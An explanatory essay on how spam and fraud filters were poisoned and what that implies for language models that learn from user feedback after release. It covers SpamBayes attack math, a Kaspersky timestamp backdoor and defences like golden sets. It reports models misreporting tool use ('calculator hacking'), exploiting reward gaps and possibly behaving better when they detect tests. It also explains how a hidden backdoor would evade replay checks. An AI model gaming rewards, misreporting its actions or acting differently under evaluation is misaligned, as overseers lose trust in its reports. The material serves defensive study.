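# What the fight against spam and fraud teaches about language models that learn from their users

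## How spam filters and language models learn after release

A spam filter separates unwanted email from the rest. It is one kind of abuse filter, a program that sorts messages, payments or accounts into legitimate and abusive. Abuse filters usually use a classifier, which is a model that assigns each input one of a few labels, such as spam or not spam. Email providers and payment companies have retrained these classifiers for decades because spammers and fraudsters keep changing their methods to get past them. Much of the data for retraining comes from the traffic being filtered, so spammers and fraudsters produce part of it, and some have tried to corrupt it.

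Most language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, used to stay fixed between releases. Some now undergo post-deployment learning, in which a developer changes a released model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) with data from its use. Anyone with an account can contribute to that data. The experience with filters could suggest several lessons for these models. The filters' safeguards may also work for language models, or language models may be exposed in a way that filters never were. One can also conclude that attackers' income matters more than the quality of any classifier, or that a model should learn only from feedback its developer has reason to trust. People who hold these views have seldom responded to one another, and most wrote about their own systems, so comparing filters with language models requires drawing on literatures that developed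 separately.

### How a spam filter learns

Engineers begin with a collection of messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. A training program gives a weight to each feature of a message (a word, a link, the sender's domain), positive if the feature is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. To classify a new message, the filter adds the weights of its features to a starting score and converts the total, z, into a probability of spam, 1/(1 + e^−z). For example, if the starting score is −2, "pills" carries +2.5 and "unsubscribe" carries +0.5, a message with both words scores 1. That gives a 73% probability of spam, and the filter moves the message to the spam folder. This method is called logistic regression, and real filters apply it, or something like it, to millions of features at once.

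Once a spam filter is running, its users correct it. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, is an early account from inside Google that cites nothing later than 2007. Gmail users could click "Report Spam" on a bad message in the inbox and "Not Spam" on a good one in the spam folder. Google used these clicks to keep a running tally of how much spam and legitimate mail came from each sending address and domain. It turned the tally into a reputation score, and mail from sources with a very low score went straight to spam. The clicks also fed a learning system that inferred new rules from labelled messages. Both methods had to work fast because the source and content of messages could change by the hour during a dedicated campaign, such as a phishing attack on one bank's customers.

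Many users never reported anything, and few looked in the spam folder. Users also labelled only the filter's mistakes, so the engineers had to guess which of the remaining messages it had classified correctly. Suppose a new kind of spam reaches 1,000 inboxes and draws 300 reports. If the engineers count unreported messages as good mail, the other 700 copies enter the next training set as examples of good mail. Taylor and colleagues noted this danger and said they used several heuristics against it when sampling messages, but did not describe them.

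Spammers contribute to the training data even when they aren't trying to influence it, because they write the messages and some of those messages are mislabeled. They can also supply labels. Google's engineers found spammers using programs to create thousands of free accounts and passing the picture puzzles meant to stop them to human solvers. The spammers wanted to send spam from a reputable domain, but each account also let them mark messages as spam or not spam.

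### Evasion and poisoning

A spammer can get the pill advertisement past the filter described above in two different ways. One is to pad it with a word that the filter associates with office mail. If "meeting" has a weight of −1.5, the message scores −0.5, the probability of spam drops to 38%, and the advertisement reaches the inbox. This is called evasion, which means shaping an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Evasion doesn't change the filter's weights, so the trick works only for messages that contain the padding.

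Alternatively, the spammer can send pill advertisements to several hundred accounts they control and click "Not Spam" on every one. At the next retraining, those clicks count as evidence that "pills" is an ordinary word, and its weight falls from 2.5 to, say, 1. The original message, with no padding, now also scores −0.5 and gets through. This is called poisoning, which means supplying training data meant to make the next version of a model behave as the attacker wants. Poisoning takes more preparation than evasion, and the spammer has to wait for the retraining. But the filter then makes the same mistake for every recipient and every other seller of pills until somebody notices and corrects it.

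To evade a filter, spammers needed some knowledge of how it would respond, and they got it by experiment. Taylor and colleagues wrote that spammers regularly tested whether their messages arrived. For that reason, Google did not sort the spam folder by score, although doing so would have helped people find misfiled mail. Taylor and colleagues reported no case of poisoning.

### How a language model learns from a rating

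A language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, given the text so far. To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model computes the probabilities using numbers called weights. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for others to build on, has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for any one token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict a vast body of existing text. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably give the kind of answer people want.

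Preference tuning is the later training that makes a model likelier to give responses that people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. Suppose a programmer asks how to undo the last change to a project without losing any work, the model replies with a command that deletes the work, and the programmer clicks the thumbs-down button. The service logs the question, the reply and the click. At the next update a program converts the click into a reward signal, the number that tells training how good a response was; here it might be −1. For each weight, the program then works out whether a small increase would make that reply more or less probable, and moves the weight by

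change = step size × reward × slope of log(probability of the reply).

A reward of −1 moves every weight in the direction that makes the reply less probable. One click might lower the chance of the same bad reply only from 30% to 29.9%, but thousands of similar clicks add up. The model uses the same weights for all its replies, so its answers to other questions also shift slightly.

Laboratories use several variants of this procedure. Some have people compare two replies, and some train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. In all of them, the feedback is less informative than a click in Gmail. Clicking "Not Spam" gives the filter the right label because there are only two, whereas a thumbs-down shows only that one reply was poor, not which reply would have been better.

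Feedback can also be inferred from users' behaviour, without a feedback button. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit, learns this way. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, a summary of Cursor's method by the software vendor ZenML, gives a simplified version of the reward: +0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below one in four.

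Around 2022 GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used an older design for the same task that was much more like a spam filter. A separate logistic regression with 11 hand-chosen features hid any suggestion that it estimated had less than a 15% chance of acceptance. Cursor instead trained the language model itself to make that decision. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. As ZenML points out, a model that only holds back its weakest suggestions will raise its acceptance rate without improving the others.

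### How a released model can change

Language models most commonly learn from their users through periodic retraining. The developer logs conversations and ratings for weeks or months, selects from them, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. This gives people time to look at the data, and users' ratings of the current model affect only later versions.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, shortens that cycle to hours when it runs almost continuously. The method behind Tab works best with "on-policy" data, meaning replies from the same version of the model that the training is about to change. Once the weights change, the old data starts to become outdated, so the developer has to release the new version, gather fresh responses to it and train again. ZenML reports that Tab's cycle takes an hour and a half to two hours and can draw on more than 400 million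 requests a day.

In federated learning, users' raw data stays on their devices. Each device computes an update from its own data, and a server combines the updates.

Stored memory changes what a model does without changing its weights. The service saves notes about a user, such as that she writes in Python and likes short answers, and inserts them into the text the model receives in later conversations. If she deletes a note, it no longer affects later conversations. A false note planted in her account can harm her, but it usually affects only that account. Training on users' ratings, by contrast, changes the weights for everyone who uses the new version. The effect of any one rating can't be looked up and deleted, because it is spread over a very large number of weights and mixed with the effects of all the other ratings.

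### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor has published the most detailed description of a language model learning almost continuously from its users. In March 2026 the company released Composer 2, a model built on Kimi K2.5 for agentic coding, in which the model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor trained the model in two phases before release, first on predicting more text to deepen its knowledge of code, then with large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

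*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a third kind of training, which took place after release. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, or saved version of the model's weights. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns them into rewards. A training program uses the rewards to calculate how to adjust all the model's weights, then applies the changes. The company runs the new checkpoint through a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, to check whether anything has become significantly worse. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one for people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day.

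Cursor could already train on simulated coding sessions, but it added real ones because a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it. Jackson and colleagues wrote that simulating a user always introduces some error, whereas live sessions involve real people with real aims. However, live sessions provide a weak training signal. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the infrastructure, explained why in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview from the weeks after the launch. In simulation, a developer can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the outcomes, but a real user makes a request once and sees one attempt. Cursor therefore needs very large batches of feedback for an update to do more good than harm.

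Cursor measured the gain with an A/B test on the earlier Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different groups of users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures without sample sizes or margins of error, and did not say how many rounds of the loop produced them. The improvements are modest, but a company with Cursor's traffic can repeat the process daily. The figures also cover only what Cursor chose to count. An edit can stay in a project for months and still contain a security hole, and Composer learned more than once to exploit gaps in its reward signal.

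Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor could not build a model from scratch using live feedback, because people will not use a bad model and so will give it no feedback. He described the signals as moments when a user was "happy or sad" about the model's work. Cursor was then trying to shorten the interval between versions, though Cassano expected it to lengthen again as the model took on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expected longer tasks to make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would be judging finished work. They were also exploring versions of Composer specialised for particular organisations.

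Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that the company may train its models on a user's prompts, code and editor actions if the user turns off Privacy Mode. With the mode on, Cursor promises never to train on the customer's code. Enterprise teams have it on by default, and their administrators can prevent members from switching it off. The models are therefore more likely to learn from individuals and small teams, whose identity and good faith are harder for Cursor to check than those of a company under contract.

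### Changes since March 2026, and practice elsewhere

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 and renamed the company's editor Grok Build on 30 November (Ehsan, 2026, *The Cursor Name Is Gone*), but the core of the product stayed the same. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, credits that model's improvement to harder simulated tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and written hints inserted at the point where the model went wrong. Neither that post nor the company's announcements of its three later models mentions live training. This is only weak evidence that the loop has stopped, because the posts explain how Cursor built each model before release, and the loop began only after release.

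User data remained important in another form. Cursor trained the first of those later models, Grok 4.5, with SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX had absorbed in February (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, says that the training data included trillions of tokens recording how people work with code and with coding agents. The model, which does general office work as well as programming, therefore learned from logged use in a large batch. A footnote to the announcement shows how hard it is to keep track of so much material. An old copy of Cursor's own code had accidentally got into the training data and given the model an advantage on CursorBench. The company could not say how large the advantage was, and removed the copy from the data for future models.

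The developers described more data selection for the next version. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, mentions curated data generated by other models and automated checks to remove problematic examples. Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7* reports a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours.

SpaceXAI has also had to cut back on the user data it keeps. In July 2026 users found that its earlier command-line tool, also called Grok Build, uploaded files from their computers. One user who had run it in a home directory reported seeing it upload SSH keys, a password manager's database, documents and photos. Willison (2026) recorded in *15th July 2026* that Musk promised to delete everything uploaded up to then, and that the company switched data retention off by default. The promise was about storage, but it also affects training, because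 a developer cannot later train on logs it has not kept.

OpenAI and Anthropic also treat consumers and businesses differently. OpenAI has let ChatGPT users keep their conversations out of training since April 2023, and by default it does not train on data businesses send through its API. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would ask consumers whether it could train on their chats with Claude, but exempted its commercial services. Both companies release new weights in distinct versions, typically weeks or months apart, and can train a new version on user ratings, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for an April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

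## How attackers have poisoned filters that learn

There is less public evidence of attackers poisoning filters than one might expect after decades of retraining. Researchers have poisoned filters in the laboratory and measured the damage precisely, but they had to guess what a real attacker could and would do. Companies have seen real attacks but have rarely published figures on the harm. Nearly all of this evidence concerns email and antivirus software, and comparable evidence about payment fraud is hard to find.

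### How SpamBayes scores an email

Many of the laboratory attacks targeted SpamBayes, a free filter that learns from its users' email. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, chose it for their experiments in 2008, partly because people had downloaded it more than 700,000 times. SpamBayes gives each word its own score by counting the emails that contain it, so the effect of a poisoned email can be worked out on paper. For a word w, the score is

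P(w) = N_H·n_S(w) / (N_H·n_S(w) + N_S·n_H(w)).

Here N_H and N_S are the numbers of legitimate and spam emails in the training set, and n_H(w) and n_S(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The score ranges from 0 for a word found only in legitimate mail to 1 for a word found only in spam. If the training set has as many spam emails as legitimate ones, the score is the proportion of emails containing the word that are spam.

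A few sightings of a word are weak evidence, so SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value. Call the adjusted score f(w). When a new email arrives, SpamBayes picks up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then combines the scores using a statistical test devised by Ronald Fisher, which produces two numbers:

H = 1 − C(−2 Σ ln f(w))

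S = 1 − C(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

The sums run over the chosen words. C is the cumulative chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per word, a standard function that rises from 0 to 1 as the total in brackets grows. Words with low scores make the first total large, which brings H close to 0, and words with high scores bring S close to 0 in the same way. The email's overall score is (1 + H − S)/2. SpamBayes treats an email as legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, as spam if it scores more than 0.9, and as "unsure" if it scores anything in between. An email with many strong words of both kinds is usually marked "unsure", because H and S are then both close to 0 and the overall score is close to 0.5.

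Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails, and the word "turbine" appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and 2 of the spam. Its score is 2/22, or 0.09. An attacker now sends 101 emails that contain "turbine", and they enter the training set labelled as spam, making up 1% of the new total. N_S rises to 5,101 and n_S to 103, so the score becomes

(5,000 × 103) / (5,000 × 103 + 5,101 × 20) ≈ 0.83.

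A more common word, found in 100 legitimate emails and 10 spam emails, also starts at 0.09, but the same 101 emails raise it only to about 0.52. A word found in 1,000 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails reaches only 0.16. A few poisoned emails therefore affect rare words the most. This helps the attacker, because rare words, such as product names and colleagues' surnames, are often the best evidence that an email is part of someone's ordinary correspondence.

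Before the attack, a legitimate email whose verdict depends on ten words like "turbine" has an overall score of almost exactly 0. If the attack emails contained all ten words, the score rises to 0.99 and the email goes to the spam folder. If they contained only five, the score rises to about 0.32 and SpamBayes labels the email "unsure". These scores leave out the adjustment for rare words.

### Poisoning SpamBayes in the laboratory

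Researchers were trying to poison word-counting filters by 2004, and software vendors disagreed about whether it could work. Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that the vendors' opinions depended on what they sold. Those that made word-counting filters dismissed the threat, while those that made other kinds of filter insisted it was real. Much of the argument was about padding spam with harmless words to evade a filter, rather than about poisoning.

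In an early experiment in 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd corrupted a filter's training by adding common English words to the spam it learned from. The filter started to reject more legitimate mail. In one test, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%, and in another from 94% to 84%.

Graham-Cumming tried the opposite, making a filter let more spam through. The filter retrained itself on every message, using its own classification as the label. Graham-Cumming sent it up to 341,700 decoys, each with the header of a real spam email and a single random eight-letter string as its text. The filter correctly classified them as spam, so each decoy increased N_S in the formula above but left n_S(w) unchanged for every real spam word, which made those words look less typical of spam. The filter caught 99.80% of spam before the attack and just under 97% after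 it. Only 101 of the 3,417 real spam messages got through, or one for every 3,400 or so decoys. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, but either impractical or easy to defeat.

Nelson and colleagues found an attack that takes far less effort. They assumed that the attacker could write any text in the body of an email but could not choose the headers, and that every attack email would enter the training set as spam. The last assumption is realistic because the emails are spam, so a user who labels them honestly helps the attacker. They built an inbox of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on emails from the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on nine tenths of the inbox, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every tenth.

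In the dictionary attack, each attack email contains an enormous list of words. All the attacker needs to know about the victim is which language they use. Adding a word to the list does not affect the scores of the other words on it, and raising a word's score can never lower the overall score of an email that contains it, so a longer list is never worse for the attacker. One version used a spelling dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings.

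Just 101 attack emails using the Usenet list, 1% of the training messages, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most people would gain nothing from such a filter. A spammer would benefit if victims switched it off, because they would then see all the spam. Barreno (2008) describes the same experiments in the doctoral thesis *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* and adds that the size of the training set and its proportion of spam made little difference.

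The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests because the emails were huge. When Nelson and colleagues used 204 attack emails, about 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. Justin Mason, who had worked on the 2004 experiment, raised this point on the SpamBayes mailing list soon after the paper appeared. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) suggested that limiting the number of words the filter learns from each message might help. Mason also noted that the attack closely resembled the 2004 one and that spammers did not seem to have used it in the four years since.

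In Nelson and colleagues' focused attack, the attacker tries to block one particular email. Their example is a contractor who wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a client. The contractor sends the client spam containing words that the bid is likely to include, such as the names of the competitor's products and staff. After the filter is retrained on this spam, the spam scores of those words rise sharply, while those of other words fall slightly because the training data contains more spam.

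To test this, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, SpamBayes changed its verdict on 60% of the targets. The attack's strength is uncertain because the two accounts of the experiments disagree. Nelson and colleagues reported that SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time when the attacker sent 100 emails to an inbox of 5,000 and knew half the target's words. Barreno, averaging over 200 runs, put the figure at nearly 100%. In both accounts, the attack worked better when the attacker knew more of the words.

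The contents of an automated email are especially easy to guess. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz applied this idea to online elections. Helios, an online voting system, uses a standard template to email voters the credentials they need to vote. An attacker could send spam containing the template's words, so that a filter learns to discard the invitations and some people never get to vote. The researchers tested the attack on Bogofilter, a filter similar to SpamBayes, in an isolated laboratory without human users.

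Other filters may share this weakness. According to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), the same basic algorithm as SpamBayes is used by Bogofilter, the learning component of SpamAssassin and the email program Thunderbird. The damage from the attacks would depend on how much each filter relies on that algorithm. SpamAssassin, for example, combines it with other methods.

### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

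Some newer filters use neural networks, and the effect of a poisoned email on these cannot be calculated by hand. The Russian security company Kaspersky tested one of its own and published the results in *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* on its research site, Securelist. The network, DeepQuarantine, delays suspicious emails so that Kaspersky can rescan them after updating its spam rules. It looks only at technical headers, such as the name of the program that sent the email and the Message-Id, a string that identifies the message.

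Kaspersky automatically generates the training labels for its DeepQuarantine model. The company's main spam engine scans customers' email and, if a customer has agreed to share data, the engine's verdicts become labels. An attacker can therefore influence the labels by emailing these customers, without needing a feedback button. In Kaspersky's scenario, the attacker wants a rival company's emails to be quarantined. They send Kaspersky's customers emails whose headers imitate the rival's but whose text contains a known phishing link. The engine correctly labels these emails as spam. DeepQuarantine receives only the headers, so it learns to associate the rival's headers with spam.

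The researchers simulated this by adding fake headers to the data in amounts from 0.1% to 10%. Once the fakes exceeded about 5%, the network tended strongly to quarantine the rival's genuine emails. An attacker would struggle to do this unnoticed, because if the training data held 100 million emails, they would have to send more than 5 million.

A second version needed much less data. Some email programs include the time of sending in the Message-Id, so the researchers gave the fake headers the date on which Kaspersky would release the next version of the network. This created a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a trigger is present, in this case the date. Poisoning 0.1% of the data, or 100,000 emails out of 100 million, was enough to make the network treat the rival's emails from release day as suspicious. At 1%, the network relied mainly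 on the timestamp and also quarantined more emails from other companies whose Message-Ids began with a timestamp.

Kaspersky's usual quality measures, precision (the share of spam verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of spam that the network catches), barely changed in either test. One likely reason is that the test data contained the same proportion of fakes as the training data, with the same false labels, so the network's mistakes on the fakes were counted as correct. When the researchers then moved the trigger date a year ahead, testing before release showed no sign of the attack. They knew which headers the network used and how Kaspersky collected its data, both of which an outsider would have to discover.

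### False votes in webmail

Nelson and colleagues let their attacker add only emails labelled as spam to the training set. They noted that an attacker who could also add emails labelled as legitimate might get spam into the inbox. Webmail users can label emails as legitimate with the "Not Spam" button. In the SpamBayes formula, a word found in 20 spam emails and 2 legitimate ones scores 0.91. Adding 101 more emails that contain the word and are labelled as legitimate lowers its score to 0.17.

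Spammers were using the "not spam" button on a large scale by 2011. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using networks of hijacked computers to control large numbers of stolen email accounts, which voted "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes made the senders look more reputable, so the spammers could keep using the same internet addresses for longer. The paper also introduced a method of grouping accounts that voted alike, which identified 1.1 million accounts as possibly hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. It was nearly ten times as effective as existing methods, which looked for stolen accounts that sent spam.

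Hijacked computers were plentiful at the time. Ramachandran (2011), in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, estimated that networks of them sent more than 90% of all spam. The 1.1 million accounts are good evidence of how much effort spammers put into false votes, but not of how much extra spam reached people's inboxes.

In the best-known attacks on Gmail, spammers tried to skew its classifier by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, described at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 in *Attacks against machine learning*. He wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups did this regularly. Google could count only the attempts it noticed, so there may have been more.

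Google published no measure of how well the campaigns worked. They may have achieved little, because Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, and corrupting one of them would not necessarily get a message delivered. The spammers' persistence suggests that they expected some benefit, but they couldn't see inside the filter and may have been wrong.

### Feedback used against other people

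Attackers can also use feedback to get someone else's legitimate content blocked. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and lists competition and revenge among the motives. A post on a black-market forum discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. In 2017, users of the anonymous forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores to push it down the rankings. Such ratings can affect a ranking without retraining any classifier, so the CNN case is only loosely related to poisoning a spam filter.

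Instead of filing complaints, some attackers added fake engagement to innocent people's content, either to hide which accounts were paying for engagement or to get Google to punish the innocent users. Bursztein described countless such cases. The email equivalent would be reporting a competitor's newsletter as spam. Gmail still learns from spam reports, according to Google's help page *Report spam in Gmail*.

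The clearest evidence of harm comes from antivirus software, which sorts files much as a spam filter sorts messages. Antivirus companies share suspicious files and verdicts on them, often through Google's VirusTotal service. This helps them keep up with new viruses, but it also lets one company's mistake become another's training label or detection rule.

Kaspersky demonstrated the problem in a 2010 experiment. VirusTotal received ten harmless files and was told that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 other companies had flagged them as dangerous. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, described a similar experiment to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to an antivirus testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at once, and half of the products did a week later, although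 Dr.Web had never marked them as malicious.

Attackers used the same weakness against real customers. In March 2013, according to the Reuters report *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* (iTnews, August 2015), many customers called Microsoft to complain that its antivirus program had quarantined code for their printers. After about six hours, Dennis Batchelder, who directed the company's anti-malware research, found that somebody had inserted malicious code into the legitimate printer file. Microsoft had correctly classified the altered file as malicious, but the original looked so similar that the program blocked it too. Over the following months, Batchelder's team found thousands of good files that someone had altered in this way.

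Other companies had similar experiences. Avast found doctored network drivers in versions for different languages. AVG received batches of altered files about four times a year for roughly four years, the last in early 2013. Kaspersky said that in November 2012 an unknown party had tricked its software into flagging files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

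Two former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had secretly run a campaign of this kind against its competitors for more than ten years. Kaspersky strongly denied it, and Reuters had no evidence connecting the company to the printer incident. Dr.Web's head also doubted the accusation, saying such an attack could work only against companies that did not analyse files themselves. The total damage is unknown. Antivirus programs block good files by mistake for many other reasons. Security executives told Reuters that companies caught many of the incidents after only a few customers noticed a problem.

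## The case that the filters' safeguards carry over

Spammers regularly tried to skew Gmail's classifier. Bursztein advised engineers to expect such attempts and guard against them by limiting how much of the training data any one user supplies, comparing each new classifier with the previous one, requiring it to pass a fixed set of test cases, and never letting user feedback trigger a penalty directly. Bursztein was writing about abuse filters in 2018, so it is an extrapolation to say that the same precautions would protect a language model that learns from its users.

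There is a good argument that the safeguards carry over, because most of them work without identifying an attacker. Poisoning does harm only by changing what a model does, so a developer who measures each new version before release can reject a bad one without knowing whether a spammer, a software bug or a careless labeller caused the problem. An attacker has to get enough data past the limits, cause a change that the tests miss, and hope nobody notices it after release. If somebody does notice, the developer can roll the service back to an earlier checkpoint. On this view, poisoning is one more source of bad updates, which companies that release software every day already know how to contain. Cursor, for instance, evaluated each new version of Composer before releasing it.

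### Limits on each user's share

Limiting each user's influence stops a small group from supplying most of the evidence about some kind of message. Bursztein suggested either capping the number of examples per user or giving each further example from the same user less weight. If each example counts for 90% of the one before, a user's examples can never add up to more than ten full-weight ones (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). Engineers can apply the same rule to internet addresses.

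A developer can limit thumbs-up clicks or accepted edits in the same way, but a language model covers so many subjects that the limit protects some less than others. Suppose each account may contribute ten ratings to a training set of a million. If only 40 of those ratings concern an obscure software library, and ten of them come from one account, that user has supplied a quarter of the evidence about the library. SpamBayes had a similar weakness with rare words. The developer could also set a limit for each subject, but would first have to sort the conversations into subjects, and an attacker could pick one that nobody had listed.

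Limits also apply to accounts, not people, so an attacker can get around them by opening more accounts. Jackson and colleagues mention no per-user limit in Cursor's loop, but its very large batches dilute any one user's feedback, which has some of the effect of a limit.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

Engineers can run a new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic while only the old one's verdicts take effect, which Bursztein calls a dark launch. They can also run the new filter on stored messages, or give it to a small fraction of users in an A/B test. Two filters either agree or disagree, so engineers can count the disagreements and read a sample of them. If the new version lets through 30,000 pill advertisements that the old one blocked, they can easily see the poisoning.

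Two versions of a language model rarely give the same reply word for word, so comparing them requires judging which differences matter. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to do this on a large scale. OpenAI takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Another language model then grades the replacements for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and can later check the forecast against real traffic.

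OpenAI tested the method on four releases in its GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They could compare the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the existing tests did so in 7. The simulation's frequency forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5.

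The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. Overall, they were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which better engineering could reduce.

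Better engineering would not help much against a carefully hidden attack. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A backdoor triggered by a phrase that nobody has used yet would not show up, because the simulation replays old conversations. A planted preference for one company's products might appear in many replies, but the graders would count it only if told to look for it. OpenAI also runs an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour, which it found in retrospect would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. This is good evidence that a comparison can reveal a change nobody predicted, but calculator hacking was GPT-5.1's most common misaligned behaviour, and an attacker would aim for something rarer.

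### Golden sets and staged release

A golden set is a fixed, curated collection of test cases that a new version must handle correctly before release. For a filter, Bursztein recommended a mix of known attacks and normal content. If poisoning has taught the filter to quarantine bank statements, and the golden set includes some, the new version fails the test. The engineers must choose the cases separately from the incoming data, or the set may contain the same false labels, as Kaspersky's test data did.

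Language model developers have fixed test collections too, such as CursorBench. These work well for programming tasks, where a program can check whether the code runs. Tests for tone or judgement are harder to write because many different replies may be acceptable. Any collection also covers only a tiny part of what people ask a language model to do.

Language models can also recognise a test, whereas SpamBayes gives an email the same score whether it comes from a customer or a test set. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real or as evaluations, the model labelled traditional evaluations correctly almost every time. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, and 5.1% of the simulated conversations described above. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass a golden set and still misbehave in use. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem.

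Some faults will get past any set of tests, so developers often release a new version to a small share of users first, then to everyone if nothing goes wrong. This limits the number of people who meet a fault before somebody reports it, but it is hard to do in a loop as fast as Cursor's. If a new checkpoint is ready every five hours, four newer ones will be ready before a one-day trial of the first ends. Cursor could slow down, but its training data would then be more out of date, which Jackson and colleagues expected to raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

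### Keeping feedback separate from penalties

Bursztein's last precaution is against people who file false complaints to harm a sender. If 500 spam reports automatically blocked a sender, anyone with 500 accounts could block a competitor's newsletter. Engineers should therefore check whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence, such as the sender's reputation, before acting on it.

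A language model developer cannot follow this rule literally, because in preference tuning the feedback is the penalty. But the developer can put other steps between a click and a change to the weights. One is to train a reward model, a second model that predicts ratings, so that a click counts only as part of a wider pattern. Another is to add rewards for accuracy and safety to the reward for pleasing users. These added rewards protect the model only if they are strong enough and cover the behaviour the attacker wants to change. Mistakes are also harder to discover than in a filter. The owner of a blocked newsletter will probably notice and complain, but a user never sees the better answer that training has made less likely.

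*Bait* (2026) describes a way to check the source of the feedback when a customer's own system supplies the rewards during training. For each task, the developer mixes some openly harmful responses in with the model's own and sends them all to that system to be rated. If the harmful responses get a higher average reward than the others, the system is probably rewarding harm, and the training program substitutes rewards that discourage the model from learning from that group.

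The method would be hard to use with the public. A Cursor user normally sees one attempt at a task, and no company can send harmful replies to its customers to see whether they approve. An attacker could also pass the check by rating obvious harm honestly and lying only about the subject of the attack.

### Rejecting data that makes the model worse

Nelson and colleagues proposed a more direct defence for SpamBayes, called Reject On Negative Impact, which tests each email before the filter learns from it. They drew 20 training messages and 50 separate test messages from the existing mail. They trained one filter on the 20 training messages and another on those 20 plus the new email, then compared the two filters' mistakes on the test messages. They did this five times with different samples and rejected the email if, on average, it made the filter substantially worse.

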